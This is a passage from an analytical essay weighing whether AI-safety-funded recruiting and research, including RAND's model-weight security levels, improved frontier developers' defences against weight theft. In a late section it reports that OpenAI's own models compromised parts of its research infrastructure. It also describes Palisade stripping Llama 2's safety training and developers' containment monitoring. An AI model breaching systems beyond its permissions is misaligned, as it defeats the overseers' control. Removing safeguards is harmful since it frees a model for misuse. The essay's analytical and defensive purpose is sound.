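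Some information may also exist about people who never reached a developer. A commenter on the 2019 essay posted a survey on barriers to entering security careers, asking especially whether money was an obstacle. Staff at Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours could see the answers. If the answers included names, a follow-up could show how many respondents got security jobs, with or without a grant.

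### Effects the calculation leaves out

The formula doesn't account for timing. If warnings about theft persuade a developer to open 12 security posts six months earlier than it otherwise would have, the developer gains six person-years of work, which could matter a great deal if someone attempts a theft during those months. But the team ends up the same size, and if all 12 recruits came from banks, the community's contribution under the formula is zero.

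The formula also gives the first person on a team the same weight as the thirty-sixth. For Anthropic's two part-timers in 2022, applying a share of one half and a 50% chance that the company would not otherwise have made an equal hire gives half a part-time post. That seems too little for someone who helped set up a company's defences when it had hardly any, and whose work later staff inherited. An early recruit may also recommend people who would not otherwise have applied.

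Changing the priorities of existing security teams could matter more than recruitment. If an essay or a colleague persuades a security chief to move 5% of a 36-person team's time from compliance to defence against states, that equals 1.8 full-time jobs, close to the middle of the table. Outsiders would find the change very hard to detect, and even the security chief may not remember what prompted it.

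The calculation counts what a frontier developer gains but doesn't subtract two losses. An alignment researcher who spends three years retraining does three years less research, and a small nonprofit that loses its only security engineer to the developer may be unable to replace them. For someone deciding whether to retrain, the lost research may be larger than the developer's gain.

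## Results outside the developers, and whether their security improved

Some of the people who worried about stolen AI models worked at organisations that study attacks, sell defences or write standards. Most of them had never joined a developer's security team, but a few had left one. Much of the grant money also went to these organisations. A headcount at Anthropic or OpenAI does not include these people, though they may have influenced what the companies' own staff do.

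### RAND's report on model weights

RAND released a ten-page interim paper in 2023 and the full report in 2024. Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, a security start-up, co-wrote both. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, co-wrote the interim paper.

The authors listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk from early 2025, Lahav and Nevo gave examples ranging from leaving infected USB sticks in a car park, which almost anyone could try, to a military takeover. The authors included a method if they found it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched that it had been used in secret. The experts then estimated which attackers could carry out each method and discussed the scores in workshops. Most of them commented on fewer than half of the methods, so each published score is a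 rough average of a few opinions.

Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. The report's acknowledgments include Jason Clinton and Wim van der Schoot, the two people behind the book club for effective altruists, and Vijay Bolina, who was then DeepMind's security chief. The developers that later cited RAND's levels had therefore helped shape them.

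It is less clear who paid. RAND credits only "gifts from RAND supporters". Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, for Matheny to spend as he chose. He put some of it into a research fund on emerging technology and security. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October, recommended by Luke Muehlhauser, who co-wrote the 2019 careers essay. Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million more, which Matheny allocated to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

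These gifts could have paid for the work on model weights, but none of the grant descriptions mentions it. The money may have come from elsewhere, since RAND has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, according to its *How We're Funded*. The three gifts total $22 million, about 60 times the two grants for security training described earlier. Some of the $22 million went to a graduate school and a centre for China studies, so the ratio exaggerates how much more the funder spent on security research than on training.

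### Irregular, Palisade and the SL5 Task Force

Chaver describes Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, as a for-profit start-up that intends to sell its security technology on a large scale. Its best documented relevant work is its contribution to the RAND report, which it presents on its site in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its ties to the community include a February 2024 grant from Open Philanthropy and a workshop that Lahav and Nevo ran at an AI Security Forum. Lahav had co-written the interim paper before the grant, so the money helped an existing effort grow.

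Palisade Research's founder, Ladish, and its early funding both came from the AI safety community. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Palisade builds demonstrations of dangerous capabilities to show policymakers and the public. For one of these, BadLlama, Palisade removed the safety training from a copy of Meta's Llama 2. Such demonstrations may persuade a government to demand better security, but they don't themselves protect any servers.

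The SL5 Task Force began as a project with the Institute for Security and Technology. Its main product is the SL5 standard of May 2026, to which a MATS fellow contributed. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* has advertised a technical job there that involves designing secure data centres, attacking AI training systems to test them, and working with developers and government. There seems to be no public list of the task force's funders.

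80,000 Hours recommends all four organisations as employers, so judging its advice by developers' hires alone would miss readers who followed that advice by joining one of them.

### What each developer took from RAND

Chaver wrote that the industry had adopted RAND's report as a voluntary standard, and that the report appears in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. The companies' own documents support these claims to very different degrees.

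Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers DeepMind's models, recommends a security level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. It also adds its own level, SL2+, which is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with limited resources cause severe harm with weapons such as pathogens | SL2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
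| Help greatly with cyberattacks | SL2+ | States might want it, but defences can adapt, and more security would slow innovation |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour | SL2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Substantially speed up AI development | SL3 | A thief could use it to build more powerful models |
| Replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | SL4 | A thief could quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities |

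The reasoning about weapons depends on the thief and the user being the same person, but a capable group could steal the model and publish it, and then the people with limited resources would have it too.

Google adopted RAND's goals for each level without the specific measures RAND listed. It justified this by quoting RAND's statement that those lists were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Google may also develop or release a model without reaching the recommended level if it judges its security adequate, for example because rivals protect similar models no better. It recommends SL4 only on the understanding that the whole field adopts it.

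Anthropic has adopted less from RAND. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends RAND's SL4 to the whole industry for models that could help experts create new biological or chemical weapons worse than past pandemics, or that could do the work of large research teams. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 by itself. For the most advanced models, it plans to attempt ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched the research projects.

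This was a retreat from the earlier policy, under which Anthropic would have paused development if it could not implement the required protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's argument that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because Anthropic might otherwise fall behind.

OpenAI's documents don't clearly support Chaver's claim. The security section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, refers to general standards such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, a type of audit that business customers often ask for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from 2026, relies on the same kind of standard and doesn't mention RAND. It credits METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with the idea of a responsible scaling policy. So OpenAI's policies drew on ideas from the AI safety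 community, but apparently not on RAND's levels.

All three companies make some of their protections depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. It promises to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is the incentive problem that Ladish described in 2024.

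### Evidence on protection since 2025

The developers now describe their defences in some detail. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of planned controls, many of which it said were already in place. Employees would need a colleague's approval and a physical security key to get temporary access to model weights. The security team would search offices for listening devices and plant fake weights to catch intruders. OpenAI reports that it encrypts its weights, requires more than one person to approve access and has outsiders test its defences.

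These descriptions are more useful than a general promise, because an experienced reader can see which attacks the controls would make harder. But each company wrote its own, and neither shows how often the controls fail. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 policy, said that principles like these made the company's level of security impossible to judge. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review, welcomed the new SL2+ standard but noted that Google still relied on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

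Companies can also choose which attackers their security standards exclude. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard, which applies to its more capable models, to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A company can meet such a standard and still be vulnerable to a skilled employee.

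Outside judgements are mostly unfavourable. In their 2025 talk, Lahav and Nevo said that the industry had not sufficiently addressed many of the problems they had warned about. One example was a critical flaw in Meta's Llama Stack software that could let an attacker run malicious code on a server holding weights. Lahav's company sells security, so he benefits when developers feel unsafe, but Meta itself had announced the flaw. The most recent evidence comes from the assessments reported in December 2026, which placed both OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3.

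That result is hard to compare with Ladish's 2024 estimate that most labs stood between SL2 and SL3. His estimate was a guess, and each level now requires stronger defences because AI is making attackers more capable. If three people with AI tools could now carry out a break-in that once took ten skilled people, a developer would have to improve its defences just to stay at the same level. OpenAI and Anthropic could have much better security than they had in 2024 without having moved up the scale.

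Disclosed incidents are no easier to interpret. In 2026 AI agents became a source of breaches, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models compromised parts of its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Security* page also lists a September post about disrupting a coordinated campaign to copy a model by training on its answers. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI did not tell the public or the FBI about the hacker who read its employees' discussions.

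More disclosure is welcome, but it can make reported breaches rise even as actual breaches fall. If a company suffers ten breaches and reports one, then later suffers five and reports four, the public count quadruples while the number of breaches halves. Conversely, a company that stopped reporting breaches would appear to become safer.

AI developers have more security controls, larger teams and more explicit policies than in 2022, so their protection against ordinary criminals has probably improved. There is no good public evidence that any of them could stop a determined state.

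### Other reasons security might have improved

Even clear proof that security had improved would not show that the AI safety community's recruiting caused the improvement, because several other things changed during the same years.

AI models became far more valuable, which gave developers commercial reasons to protect them. Lahav mentioned in the talk that by early 2025 investors were discussing a valuation of $200 billion to $300 billion for OpenAI. Ladish thought companies might reach SL3 for commercial reasons alone, and OpenAI and Anthropic are apparently still below that level, so commercial reasons could explain all their progress.

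Budgets grew as well. A company that always spends 3% of its budget on security will spend ten times as much when the budget grows tenfold, even if nobody there has changed their mind about the danger.

Governments also put pressure on developers. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One of the framework's headings, about hardening "interface-access to unreleased model parameters", appears almost word for word in Google's framework, probably because both drew on the European code. By October 2026, OpenAI was asking governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

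The companies also had scares of their own. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face breach and early signs that the company's upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities as evidence of growing risk. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was running its frontier training without live internet access. These measures are mainly meant to contain AI models, but cutting a training system off from the internet also makes theft harder.

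The speed of that response complicates the case for the talent push. OpenAI made a large sacrifice within weeks of a public failure, after some of its employees had warned about security for years. A defender of the push could rightly reply that responding so fast required skilled people on hand, but most of those visible in the public record came from elsewhere in the technology industry.

Timing and wording can help to separate these causes. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, long before the Hugging Face breach, so that breach can't explain it. And a company thinking only of its customers would have little reason to adopt a scale whose upper levels concern foreign intelligence agencies. Google's use of RAND's levels is therefore fairly good evidence that RAND influenced its policy, but much weaker evidence that RAND improved its defences, which were already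 strong.

### Publishing a standard and filling a post

A published standard can reach every developer at once. Chaver gives another example of influencing companies without working at them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, publicised the idea of verifying where advanced chips are. The Trump administration later mentioned the idea in its AI Action Plan, and Nvidia developed location verification as a feature.

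Made-up numbers can illustrate the possible difference in size. If RAND's levels led three security teams of 36 people each to move 5% of their time to defence against states, that would equal 5.4 full-time jobs. A recruit adds 0.3 of a job on average if the developer had a 70% chance of hiring somebody equally good instead, so the report would be worth 18 such recruits. That falls to nine if there was an even chance that another body would have published a similar scale anyway, and to zero if the companies changed only the wording of their policies.

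A voluntary standard's main weakness is that a company can adopt only part of it, or endorse it without committing to it. Google could adopt RAND's goals without its measures, and Anthropic could recommend SL4 to everyone without promising to reach it. Neither RAND nor an engineer inside the company can rewrite the company's policy, but the engineer can make smaller, more certain improvements, such as closing an unused account or finding a forgotten copy of the weights the same afternoon.

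Security standards and in-house security teams also depend on each other. RAND drew on senior security staff at frontier companies to judge which attacks were realistic, and an outsider without such contacts would have had to guess. Standards in turn create security jobs. The measures Google suggests for SL2+ include dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response, and Anthropic's 2024 plan called for an in-house team with experience of state-backed hackers.

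Chaver thought the weakest step was turning research proposals into usable tools. Groups such as RAND were producing good proposals, but few organisations outside the developers were building the tools. Some engineers who know a frontier developer's systems may therefore do more good by leaving its security team to do that work than by staying.
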